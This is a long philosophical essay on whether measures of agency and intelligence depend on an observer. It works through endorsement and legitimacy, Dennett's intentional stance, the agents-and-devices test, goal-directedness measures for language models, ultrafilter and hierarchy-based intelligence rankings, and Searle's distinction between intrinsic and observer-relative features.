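An observer can endorse something that doesn't deserve it, and Demski's second concept, legitimacy, is a standard for judging whether it does. He writes, "Legitimacy relates to endorsement in the same way that good relates to utility". Utility is an abstract account of what any agent prefers, while "good" refers to what we actually care about. Endorsement likewise applies to agents in general, while legitimacy is what humans care about in reasoning. Demski counts a way of reasoning as legitimate if it has "a reliable tendency toward the truth".

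Correct mathematical proofs are legitimate in this sense, and so is the scientific method when people carry it out well. Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own source of reward, is not legitimate. Only some drugs affect a person's reasoning legitimately. This sense of "legitimate" differs from the one applied to measures.

Demski accepts that our present endorsements could be mistaken. For example, a child forced to do maths homework may later love maths and be grateful. But later approval doesn't prove legitimacy, since an addictive drug can produce it too. He thinks anyone who built a superintelligent AI to override people's endorsement for the sake of legitimacy would be imposing their own guess about what is legitimate, and he calls this bad behaviour.

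A familiar fraud shows how a credulous observer goes wrong. A tipster writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, he writes only to those who got the right tip, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct tips in a row. If she uses the farmer's method, she gives the next tip an 11/12 (92%) chance of being right, but the correct probability is 50%.

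Her error is to treat the tips she received as a fair sample of all the tips he sent. Asking other people what they received would help her, but studying her own ten letters more carefully would not. Like a machine that fools judges in conversation, a process can win endorsement because it is good at impressing the observer rather than at the task.

A more suspicious observer would be harder to fool. Suppose she thinks that one tipster in a thousand is right 90% of the time and the rest are guessing. After ten correct tips, she thinks there is a 26% chance that this one is genuine, and she expects his next tip to be right 61% of the time. If she knows nothing about shares and following him costs nothing, she will still follow him. Endorsement therefore doesn't distinguish between her slight trust and the first observer's near-certainty.

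Her endorsement is genuine, because she would adopt the adviser's conclusions, and Demski's formula requires only that. It counts as an error only when compared with a standard such as legitimacy, or with his true accuracy.

### Merit that the observer can't recognise

A limited observer can also make the opposite error. The novice who mistakes a winning queen sacrifice for the worst move on the board won't want to copy it, so he won't endorse it if he knows nothing about the program that played it. If he knows that the program has won its last hundred games, he probably will endorse the move, even though it still looks terrible to him. Endorsement thus lets an observer recognise merit that he can't understand, but only if he knows that the player or adviser has a good record.

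Sometimes the observer knows the agent's conclusion but can't use it. A commenter on *Vingean Agency* imagined a mediocre physicist whose colleague has just invented general relativity. He knows she believes that time and space are relative, but he doesn't understand what that means and goes on using Newton's physics. Demski answered that the physicist can accept the statement without understanding it. But he admitted that if she starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard, the physicist may need a special model of her behaviour that doesn't follow from his own ideas about what to do.

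A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* raised a different difficulty for capable observers, asking whether Alice can recognise only agents "as strong as" herself. If she plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, even if Carol would.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* also defines efficiency relative to an observer. An agent is instrumentally efficient "relative to you" if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of. In chess, a weak club player and a grandmaster may both be efficient relative to a beginner, while only the grandmaster is efficient relative to the club's champion. Arbital drops "relative to you" only for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, which would almost surely be superintelligent. This is a sensible way to choose a demanding observer, but whether any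 lesser agent counts as efficient still depends on who is judging.

Children are a harder case for Demski. The commenter who raised erosion considers them "strongly agents", although an adult does everything more competently. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals, so they often qualify as agents. For the remaining cases, he suggests judging from "smaller" perspectives, with less time, memory or data than the observer has. He had already revised his definition to allow for limited observers. An earlier version assumed that the observer always finds the best option, which would have made it harder to recognise agents with limited means.

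Another commenter suggested limiting the observer's actions instead. A toddler may struggle to pick up a toy, but an adult who had to do it by specifying the angle of every joint would probably do worse.

These suggestions let a strong observer give weaker agents some credit, but someone must also choose how much of the observer's knowledge or skill to take away. An observer who loses enough of either will endorse a thermostat.

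## The agents-and-devices test of Orseau, McGill and Legg

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. He thought this way of talking was justified wherever it predicts a system's behavior well. Orseau, McGill and Legg turned his idea into a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent.

### The intentional stance

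Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes the thing will work as its maker intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For example, we expect a chess computer to leave a knight alone if taking it would cost a rook.

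Dennett says this strategy works on people almost all the time, and also on mammals, fish and even clams. An electrician once used it to explain to him how to protect a water pump from lightning, which "wants" the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the full sense. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says we can detect it only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it works.

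In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, looks for something that the intentional stance adds to a mechanical account. Different sights and smells lead an animal to seek food in many ways. Calling them all "food-seeking" identifies what they have in common, which physiology is unlikely to show. By this standard there is little reason to credit a thermostat with beliefs, since it does one thing in one way and describing its switch is enough to explain that.

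### Turning two stances into one probability

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the physical and intentional stances and leaves out the design stance. Describing a system as a device means giving a rule from inputs to outputs, while describing it as an agent means giving a goal and leaving the observer to work out which outputs would serve it.

Orseau, McGill and Legg discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For a thermostat, a mechanical description and one in terms of goals are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of the go program AlphaGo, which plays well even when it only reacts to the board and doesn't search ahead. But a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of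 apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

To calculate a probability, the observer records the system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. He has a list of device models, and each model $d$ has a weight $w_d$ and gives some probability to the outputs he saw. The weighted average is

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

He calculates $M_g$ in the same way from a list of goals. For each goal he works out the best action at every step, and he assumes that an agent with that goal chooses a best action except for some proportion of slips. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior probability of 1/2 each, so by Bayes' rule

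$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be an agent or a device before seeing its behaviour. If the agent models give the observed behaviour an average probability of 0.02 and the device models 0.005, the probability of agency is 0.02/0.025, or 0.8. The observer then thinks of a new mechanical rule that gives the behaviour a probability of 0.155. If he assigns this rule a tenth of the device weight, the device average rises to 0.02 and the probability of agency falls to 0.5. It falls because the observer, like Turing's man, has found out the rules, not because the system has changed. A second observer who never thinks of the new rule, but initially believes that only one system in five is an agent, also arrives at 0.5.

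If the observer were certain of a mechanical rule that predicts every output, $M_d$ would be 1 and the probability of agency could never exceed 0.5, even if a goal also predicted every output. The two explanations compete in the agents-and-devices test, so the success of the mechanical one counts against agency. Dennett would probably object that physical predictions can succeed without making the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires any less real. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he compares a Martian, who charts people's physical paths, with an Earthling, who predicts them from their beliefs and desires. He says the Earthling's success would seem miraculous to anyone without the intentional strategy, because human affairs contain real patterns that survive all sorts of physical disturbance.

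### Choosing the priors

Orseau and colleagues suggest an ideal list of devices that includes every rule a program can compute, with a weight of $2^{-\ell_d}$ for a program of $\ell_d$ bits. An observer with this list can't discover a new mechanism because the list already contains them all. A mechanism that needs a long program keeps its low weight even after somebody has written it out, so reading every number in AlphaGo's network wouldn't make the observer less inclined to call it an agent. The drop from 0.8 to 0.5 requires an observer with a shorter list or with weights that depend on what he has learned.

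The weights depend on a reference machine, as in universal intelligence. Orseau and colleagues say that this bias quickly vanishes as evidence comes in. That is true of predicting the system's next output, but it doesn't follow for the choice between agent and device, for a reason that they give themselves. One of the device programs is an interpreter that takes a goal, does the agent's planning and prints the resulting action. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, $M_d$ is at least $2^{-c}M_g$, and therefore

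$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) \le \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-c}}$$

If $c$ were 3 bits, the probability of agency could never exceed 0.89, however long the observer watched. This limit depends on the reference machine.

To weaken this effect, they suggest a "speed prior", which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This penalises a device that imitates an agent for the time it spends planning, but doesn't penalise the agent models for theirs, so now everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they count the length of each goal's program twice. For a goal that takes 10 bits to state, this divides the odds of agency by about a thousand. Some correction is clearly necessary, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large it should be.

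### A triangle and four balloons

The experiments used much shorter lists. A triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, following paths that the experimenters chose. In the device models, the next move depended only on the last move and on what was in the cell ahead. With 4 possible moves and 6 kinds of cell, there are 24 situations, and so $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The models also allowed for some randomness. There were only four goals, one for each balloon.

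| What the triangle did | Probability of agency |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 0.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 1.00 |
| Headed for magenta, then changed course for green | 1.00 |

The test classified the random triangle as a device, with a probability of 0.92. But the test only shows which of the two explanations is better, and here both were poor. Giving each of the four moves a 1/4 chance would have predicted the triangle's path better than either average did.

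Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle in the second row wants to avoid walls, but they think this impression disappears once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, the observer could not consider avoiding walls as a goal, because it was not among the four goals included. The rule might have won anyway, but the experiment did not test this.

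The last row shows most clearly how the result depends on the observer's models. For this path, Orseau and colleagues used agent models that can change goals along the way, but they also report how well the path fits agents that keep one goal throughout. To an observer who has only the single-goal models, the triangle seems to take an absurd route to the green balloon, and the device models predict the path better. With equal priors, this observer would give agency a probability of about one in a trillion. An observer who sees the same path but allows for a change of goal gives the device explanation a probability of about one in 700 trillion.

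This is observer error bias, and its direction depends on what the observer overlooks. Missing a goal, or a way of pursuing one, makes agents look like devices, while missing a mechanism makes devices look like agents.

### What "relative" means

Orseau and colleagues say that whether something is an agent is "observer-relative", because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance. They also say that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a device, so the only question is how much sense each description makes. The probability that a system is an agent therefore depends on the rival explanation as well as on the observer.

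Two observers may also want the description for different purposes. In *Rich Sutton*, notes on an essay by that AI researcher, Matuschak gives the example of a thermostat. Its owner does best to think about the temperature it is trying to maintain, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the mechanism.

Agency in this test is relative to an artificial reasoner, not to human opinion. Orseau and colleagues describe their definition as mostly non-anthropocentric and leave the question of how well it matches human judgements to later work. The observer doesn't have to be less able than the agent, as Vingean agency requires. A triangle heading straight for a balloon still counts as an agent, even though anyone can foresee each of its steps.

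### Why a score for agency is not a score for intelligence

The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon was less efficient than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon, but the observer was more certain that the slower triangle was an agent. The observer gave the device explanation a probability of about 1 in 100,000 for the slower triangle and 1 in 1,000 for the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. A longer path also gives an observer more chances to see that a goal explains the moves.

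The probability measures how strong the evidence is that a system has a goal, not how good the system is at achieving goals. A triangle that could only go to the magenta balloon would soon have a probability close to 1, but it would score very low on universal intelligence, which rewards success in many environments.

The two questions are still connected. Sutton starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He then has to explain how we know that something has a goal, and he uses Dennett's idea to do so. The agents-and-devices test also addresses whether something has a goal, but it doesn't measure the ability to achieve goals.

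### Later measures and the observer's models

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use no device models. They measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than a purely random choice would. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit, and if it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. Discovering that a simple reflex turns the mouse towards the smell would not change its score, whereas in the agents-and-devices test the reflex would be a strong rival explanation. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, so the score doesn't measure success.

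The observer now has to choose which variables the goal may be about. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 if the observer considers only whether it gets the cheese, but 1 bit if the observer considers which way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and that a system may score misleadingly low if nobody measures the variables its goal concerns. They recommend treating the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal.

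The test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them in a given decision problem. It doesn't compare predictions, so a rival mechanical explanation can't change the answer, but someone has to supply the decision problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective, because a score measures only how well a system fits the framework used to model it. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or only to claim it. They also point out that MacDermott and colleagues model a single agent, whereas two mice racing for the same cheese would each have to consider the other's reasoning.

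The objection about vague goals is less damaging to the agents-and-devices test, because the test adds up the support for all the goals on its list. Partway along the path to the green balloon, the observer could tell that the triangle was no longer heading for the magenta balloon, but not which of the others it was heading for. He can judge the triangle to be an agent without knowing which, as long as the list includes a goal close to the real one.

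An observer can also misjudge what a system is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Everitt and colleagues estimate a language model's abilities from separate subtasks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after taking noisy measurements of their heights. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 19 cm, and the model builds 18 cm, it should score 0.75. An observer who underrates its abilities and expects only 17 cm gives it 1.5, and Everitt and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign of this mistake. An observer who overrates its abilities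 gives it too low a score, with no similar sign that something is wrong.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to judge an agent's moves against its own picture of the world instead of the observer's. They had a language model find its way through grids and trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's map of each grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were the best available on the reconstructed map. An observer who looked only at the real grid might have blamed these moves on a weak goal instead of a poor map.

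The observer still has to choose a method for reading the map. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, the small neural network identified about 76% of the cells correctly, while a simpler linear method identified 39%. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced the model's imprecise representation of its own position and the goal's to a single cell each.

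## Definitions that try to do without an observer

Every measure discussed so far requires someone to choose a panel of judges, a reference machine, a baseline or a list of possible goals. Some researchers have tried to avoid one of these choices, and one claims to have a definition that needs no observer.

### An election among environments

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that universal intelligence depends on a reference machine, and that nearly all of an agent's score comes from simple environments, although almost all environments are complex. He asks only which of two agents is more intelligent, without giving either a numerical score. Each environment "votes" for the agent that earns more reward in it, however small the difference, or for a tie if they earn the same. Alexander defends ignoring the size of the difference by pointing out that for every environment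 there is another that is identical except that it multiplies all rewards by 10,000.

A rule must then turn the votes into a result. It should follow unanimous votes, and its ranking of two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, only a dictatorship meets both conditions when there are finitely many voters and at least three options (here "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal"). In a dictatorship, a single environment would decide every comparison. Alexander shows that this would be a bad measure, because for any agent there is another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the first agent's moves in that environment and earns the same reward.

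With infinitely many voters, other rules become possible. Kirman and Sondermann proved in 1972 that each of them corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a collection of winning groups of voters with these properties:

- The empty group doesn't win.
- A winning group still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- However the voters divide into two groups, one of the two wins.

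An ultrafilter specifies which groups of environments count as winning, and agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning group. The ultrafilter is "free" if no single environment is a winning group by itself, so no one environment decides every comparison. The comparison is also transitive, so if A is more intelligent than B and B is more intelligent than C, then A is more intelligent than C.

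Suppose the odd-numbered environments are mazes and the even-numbered ones are card games. A earns more in every maze and B earns more in every card game. The definition has to rank one agent above the other, but which one depends on the choice of free ultrafilter, just as the order could change between two reference machines. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different choices may measure different types of intelligence. He describes the ultrafilter as a catch-all parameter that also covers questions such as how much risk an agent should take. One such question is whether, when environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops playing once it has earned one point is more intelligent than one that carries on.

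Choosing a free ultrafilter is in some ways worse than choosing a reference machine. Suppose an agent plays like A in mazes and like B in card games, which it can tell apart by its first observation. If the ultrafilter contains the set of mazes, this agent only ties with A, although it does better in every card game. Universal intelligence would always rank it higher, though a contrived reference machine could make the gap tiny. A free ultrafilter also disregards any finite number of environments, so testing two agents in a million environments would give no evidence of which ranks higher. A tester can also report which reference machine a score depends on, but logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter.

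Alexander calls his comparisons purely theoretical. He values them because he can prove theorems about them. For example, he proves that in one narrow kind of team, better members make the team better. He leaves open whether the same is true of universal intelligence.

### A ladder of opponents

*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) removes the weights in a different way. Hibbard also thought that Legg and Hutter gave too little credit for hard environments, and that they gave agents no time to learn before counting rewards. His measure uses his earlier game, in which a predictor tries to guess an evader's next bit. The predictor is the agent and the evader is the environment. An agent passes against an evader if, from some round on, it never guesses wrong. Its score is the highest level at which it passes against every evader.

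In the simpler version, level $m$ contains every evader with at most $m$ internal states. An evader with only one state has no memory, so there are just four of them:

- one always writes 0;
- one always writes 1;
- one repeats the predictor's last guess;
- one writes the opposite of the predictor's last guess.

An agent that always repeats the evader's last bit passes against the first three. Against the fourth it is right only half the time, so it scores 0. Hibbard also compares agents that reach the same level by how many rounds they needed before they stopped making mistakes.

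This measure doesn't require anyone to measure program lengths or choose weights, so two testers who accept the game, this way of counting states and the pass mark must give an agent the same score. The pass mark is strict. An agent that could predict every evader with up to a thousand states, except for the fourth one above, would still score 0. Hibbard suggests that agents could be allowed to pass with a smaller share of correct guesses, anywhere above half, but the tester would then have to choose that share. He also starts from the view that prediction is fundamental to intelligence, which a pluralist would have no reason to accept.

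In the other version, the evaders are computer programs and each level limits their computing time, so someone has to draw up an ordered list of limits. Hibbard proposes starting with small limits. The first hundred levels could allow 1 step per round, then 2 steps, and so on, and later levels could have limits that grow as the game goes on. Suppose agent P can predict every evader that uses up to 50 steps per round, and agent Q every evader that uses up to 59, but no more. They score 50 and 59 on this list, but both would score 2 if the limits were 20, 40, 60 and so on.

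A coarser list of limits changes the numbers and can hide a difference between agents, but it can't put P above Q, because an agent that copes with a higher limit also copes with every lower one. Two lists could rank a pair of agents in opposite orders only if they contained limits that kept overtaking each other as the game went on. What counts as one step still depends on the machine that runs the evaders, but the ranking seems much less sensitive to the choice of list or machine than universal intelligence is to its reference machine. The choice of game matters more than either.

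### Taking away the interpreter

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the trouble with universal intelligence comes from separating the mind from the world. He begins with Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI is sure of the highest score only if it uses the same machine as the tester. Bennett writes $f_1$ for the agent's software, $f_2$ for the interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ for its body and surroundings. The agent's success then depends on

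$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

The same software can do well with one interpreter and badly with another, so he regards claims about the superiority of the software alone as subjective.

He compares this to Cartesian dualism, the view that mind and body are separate. He prefers the "enactive" view, on which thinking happens in and through the body and its surroundings, as when someone does a sum with pen and paper. In his framework, the agent is part of $f_3$, and the interpreter that runs everything is the universe, so nobody can choose a different one.

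Bennett also replaces the preference for short programs. Several models of a task usually fit an agent's past experience, and he recommends the one with the greatest "weakness", roughly the one that can be used to complete the most tasks. He calls this measure objective because there is no interpreter between the agent and reality. A computer can calculate weakness, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, if the vocabulary for describing tasks is finite. He reports a proof that maximising weakness is both necessary and sufficient for maximising intelligence within his framework, and experiments in which choosing the weakest model worked substantially better than choosing the shortest description.

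The diagnosis seems wrong about AIXI, though. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is still connected to the world, since it receives real rewards and its actions have real effects. It does badly because its initial expectations are terrible, and an agent with a body can have terrible expectations too. A preference for weak models is also a set of initial expectations, and Bennett calls it a prior. It may be a better prior, but that depends on how well it works, not on whether there is an interpreter.

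Counting tasks also involves choosing what to treat as one task. Suppose model P can complete three mazes and one card game, while model Q can complete one maze and two card games. P then leads by four tasks to three. If someone else counts each card game as four tasks, one for each trump suit, Q leads by nine to seven.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each card game counts once | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
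| Each card game counts as four tasks | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

P is ahead on the first count and Q on the second. P would be ahead on every count only if it could complete everything Q can and more. If Bennett replied that the agent's physical machinery determines the right description, someone would still have to say which part of the universe is that machinery, and this is one of the commitments that Abel and colleagues include in a frame. Bennett also assumes that some process labels each past decision "good enough" or "not good enough", but does not address how it does so.

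### Counting independent outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes the boldest claim, that his measure "requires no observer". He defines the intelligence density of a system $S$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here $C$ is the length in bits of a complete description of the system, and $N$ is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs.

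A multiplication table for single digits stores 100 answers of about 7 bits each, so it scores $\log_2(100)/700$, or about 0.01. Choi estimates that the rules for long multiplication take about 800 bits. These rules score 0.83 for pairs of 100-digit numbers, and the score keeps rising as the numbers get longer. He says a system "knows" a subject if $N$ can grow without limit while $C$ stays the same. A lookup table can't meet this condition because it needs more storage for every new answer. Block's imaginary conversation machine would score practically zero, however well it talked. Legg and Hutter's measure can't penalize the machine in this way, because it depends only on an agent's policy.

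Two outputs $o$ and $o'$ are independent if knowing either is no help in describing the other:

$$K(o \mid o') \approx K(o) \quad\text{and}\quad K(o' \mid o) \approx K(o')$$

$K(o \mid o')$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $o$ when it is given $o'$. A system therefore can't raise its score by saying the same thing in different words.

Choi uses this condition to answer the objection, which he credits to the philosopher John Searle, that a measure of this kind depends on the observer. He replies that independence is determined by $K$, not by observers. Two interrogators may disagree about whether one answer just rephrases another, but he thinks each of them only approximates an ideal interrogator who would always find the shortest description. On this view, a better interrogator makes the measurement more accurate.

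This reply works for the question of whether a system "knows" something, because that question is about ever longer outputs, for which the choice of reference machine hardly affects $K$. This is an advantage over universal intelligence.

The reply doesn't work for short outputs. In Choi's own example, a poet hears a difference between "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" that an ordinary compression program would measure as slight. A reference machine with a built-in thesaurus could turn "lovely" into "adorable" with a tiny program, while another machine might have to spell out the new word. These machines correspond to different ideal interrogators, so $K$ doesn't determine which interrogator is right about the two phrases.

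A bigger problem is that useless outputs can be independent. Choi admits that a source of truly random numbers passes his test. A program that repeats its input would pass too, because most long inputs are unrelated to one another, and so are their copies. If the copying program takes 80 bits and receives the same pairs of numbers as the multiplication program, it scores ten times as high. Choi rules out pseudo-random generators, which produce random-looking numbers from a fixed rule, because each output determines the next. But his definition counts responses to different inputs, and a generator that accepts starting values of any length would give mostly unrelated responses.

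He could say that the copier knows copying, just as the other program knows multiplication. To explain why multiplication is the greater achievement, or why the random source isn't intelligent, he needs something besides independence. For the random source, he appeals to whether the outputs are correct, but he also says that correctness depends on the subject and, for a conversation, on an evaluator's judgement. He counts it as a strength that $\mathcal{I}$ makes no reference to correctness, since this keeps the measure independent of observers, but it also leaves the measure with no basis for lowering the copier's score.

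Choi accepts that both $N$ and $C$ also depend on the choice of subject and level of description. For him, a brain described by its synapses and judged by its sentences is a different system from the same brain described by its molecules and judged by its proteins. Recording a neural network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 halves $C$ and doubles the score. He compares this dependence to how chemists and nuclear physicists describe the same matter with different variables. The comparison is fair, but it makes the level of description a parameter of the measure.

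### Reporting the observer along with the score

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, don't try to remove the observer. They study language models that work with tools such as search engines, and they count a system as more intelligent if a sender can transmit fewer bits for a receiver with the same agreed system to reconstruct a given target. In 100 chess games, a model needed 9.8 bits per move when it treated the record of the game as ordinary text. The same model needed 6.5 when a program listed the legal moves and restricted it to those, so the list reduced the number of bits by 3.3 per move.

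The observer decides when a reconstruction is good enough. In one experiment the targets were short stories, and a language model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. As Qin and Zhang gradually tightened the standard, from keeping the characters to also getting the conflict, events and ending right, the number of bits rose. This was almost bound to happen, because they replayed the same candidate reconstructions and a stricter judge should accept fewer of them. The result mainly shows that the judge applied the standards consistently. It also shows that a lenient judge makes a system look more intelligent.

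The result also depends on computing power. When the system could try 64 summaries of each story instead of one, the average fell from 292 bits to 128. Qin and Zhang call this relativity "a feature, not a nuisance", because people always use a system under particular conditions. They want researchers to report the observer's standard and the computing budget along with the result. This seems the right policy, although it doesn't help anyone choose between standards that rank the same systems differently.

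Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, asks how to choose between definitions. He borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of this kind can only be more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. The definition should be close to the ordinary meaning of the word, exact, fruitful for science and, less importantly, simple. Under the first criterion, people's use of the word "intelligent" helps decide which definition to adopt, even if the definition itself contains no observer. Choi relies on the same kind of evidence when he points out that his scores agree with people's intuitions about everything from rocks to brains.

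Chen applies the criteria to six definitions, one of which is that intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure. An IQ score compares a person with other test-takers, and average performance has risen by 5 to 25 points a generation. If the rise is 15 points, someone who matches the average of an earlier generation scores 100 against that generation and 85 against the next, with the same answers. The comparison group is a parameter, much like a reference machine.

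Chen argues that definitions equating intelligence with adapting to an environment, including Legg and Hutter's, are too broad. Tardigrades, for example, are microscopic animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure, but few people would call them intelligent. This objection does not seem to apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, since a tardigrade would earn very little reward in most of the environments it sums over. Chen's other objection is stronger. Nobody can test an agent in every environment, so any actual test favours agents suited to the environments it includes.

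Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. The second part excludes weather forecasting systems, which don't benefit from their predictions. He concedes that the observer's opinion affects what counts as a benefit. An observer will call an animal intelligent for licking a wound if they believe that licking helps it heal, but not if they believe that it causes infection. Chen replies that the ordinary idea of intelligence already contains subjective elements. For instance, going after marshmallows is intelligent for someone who wants them.

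But that example concerns what the agent wants, not what the observer thinks. Whether licking helps a wound heal is a matter of fact, and one of the two observers is wrong about it. Chen also says that the agent's own values determine which outcomes are better for it, so the observer has to find out what those values are, as with the preference ranking in Yudkowsky's measure. If a dog licks its wound only to relieve an itch, an observer who waits to see whether the wound heals is checking the wrong outcome.

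## Whether an observer-dependent score is a property of the agent

A chess program that found eight winning moves scored 40 bits with a novice and 0 bits with its programmer, though it played the same moves for both. Perhaps the program has two properties, one relative to each observer, as a rock has one weight on Earth and another on Mars. Or perhaps only what stays the same for both observers, such as the fact that the moves won, belongs to the program, in which case the score isn't a property of the program.

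### Hearts, chairs and pocket calculators

*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) separates features intrinsic to a physical thing from features relative to an observer. Hearts pump blood and green leaves photosynthesise whatever anybody thinks about them. An object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it would function as a chair only for people who used it or regarded it as one.

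Searle, a philosopher, thinks that computation, like being a chair, depends on an observer. A computer contains voltages, and someone has to treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1. He argues that on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He thinks a stricter definition could probably rule out the wall, but computation would still depend on somebody's interpretation. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes a later book review in which he says that the computation is observer-independent when he adds 2 and 2 himself, but relative to the people who interpret it when his pocket calculator does the same sum.

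Legg and Hutter's measure and Yudkowsky's both score what an agent achieves, regardless of what it computes, so the score doesn't depend on how we interpret the machine, as it would if intelligence were like computation. Searle himself points out that nobody claims to make carburettors out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. A room-tidying robot has to produce one too. We can interpret a wall as running a tidying program, but the room will stay untidy. The observer's role is to decide that tidiness is what gets scored.

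Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, holds that a fact can depend on people's attitudes without being a matter of opinion. He distinguishes two senses of "objective". A thing is ontologically objective if it exists independently of any mind, as mountains do but pains don't. A judgement is epistemically objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or feelings about it. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is epistemically objective, but "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is not. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people accept such things as money, but anyone who says it is a ten is wrong. Searle also counts the New York Giants' 1991 Super Bowl win as an objective fact.

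The same is true of the game that Deep Blue won against Kasparov in February 1996. Physics doesn't determine who has won a chess game, but anyone who thinks Kasparov won that one is mistaken. Searle's distinction is therefore a good reason to deny that a score is intrinsic to the agent, but not a reason to call it subjective in the epistemic sense. (Proudfoot defended the imitation game as objective in a related sense.)

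Searle also argued that superintelligent computers are no real danger to us, because they literally have no intelligence or motivation. Hibbard (2014) disagrees in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, arguing that the danger lies in how such a machine behaves. A computer that ran the whole world economy, he argues, would be very dangerous whether or not it was conscious. This seems right, and it explains why someone might want to score behaviour, but it doesn't answer Searle's question about whether there is a mind behind that behaviour.

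### Weight and food

A 10-kilogram rock weighs about 98 newtons on Earth and 37 on Mars. Both weights are facts about the rock, although each also depends on the planet. Similarly, agent A from the maze and card game example scores 0.231 on reference machine $U$ and 0.078 on $W$, and the two scores don't conflict.

The comparison with weight, though, is slightly too favorable to universal intelligence. A rock's weight is its mass multiplied by the strength of gravity, so if one rock is heavier than another on Earth, it is heavier on every planet. Changing the reference machine reverses the ranking of agents A and B, so an agent's score can't simply be some quantity the agent has, multiplied by a factor that depends on the machine.

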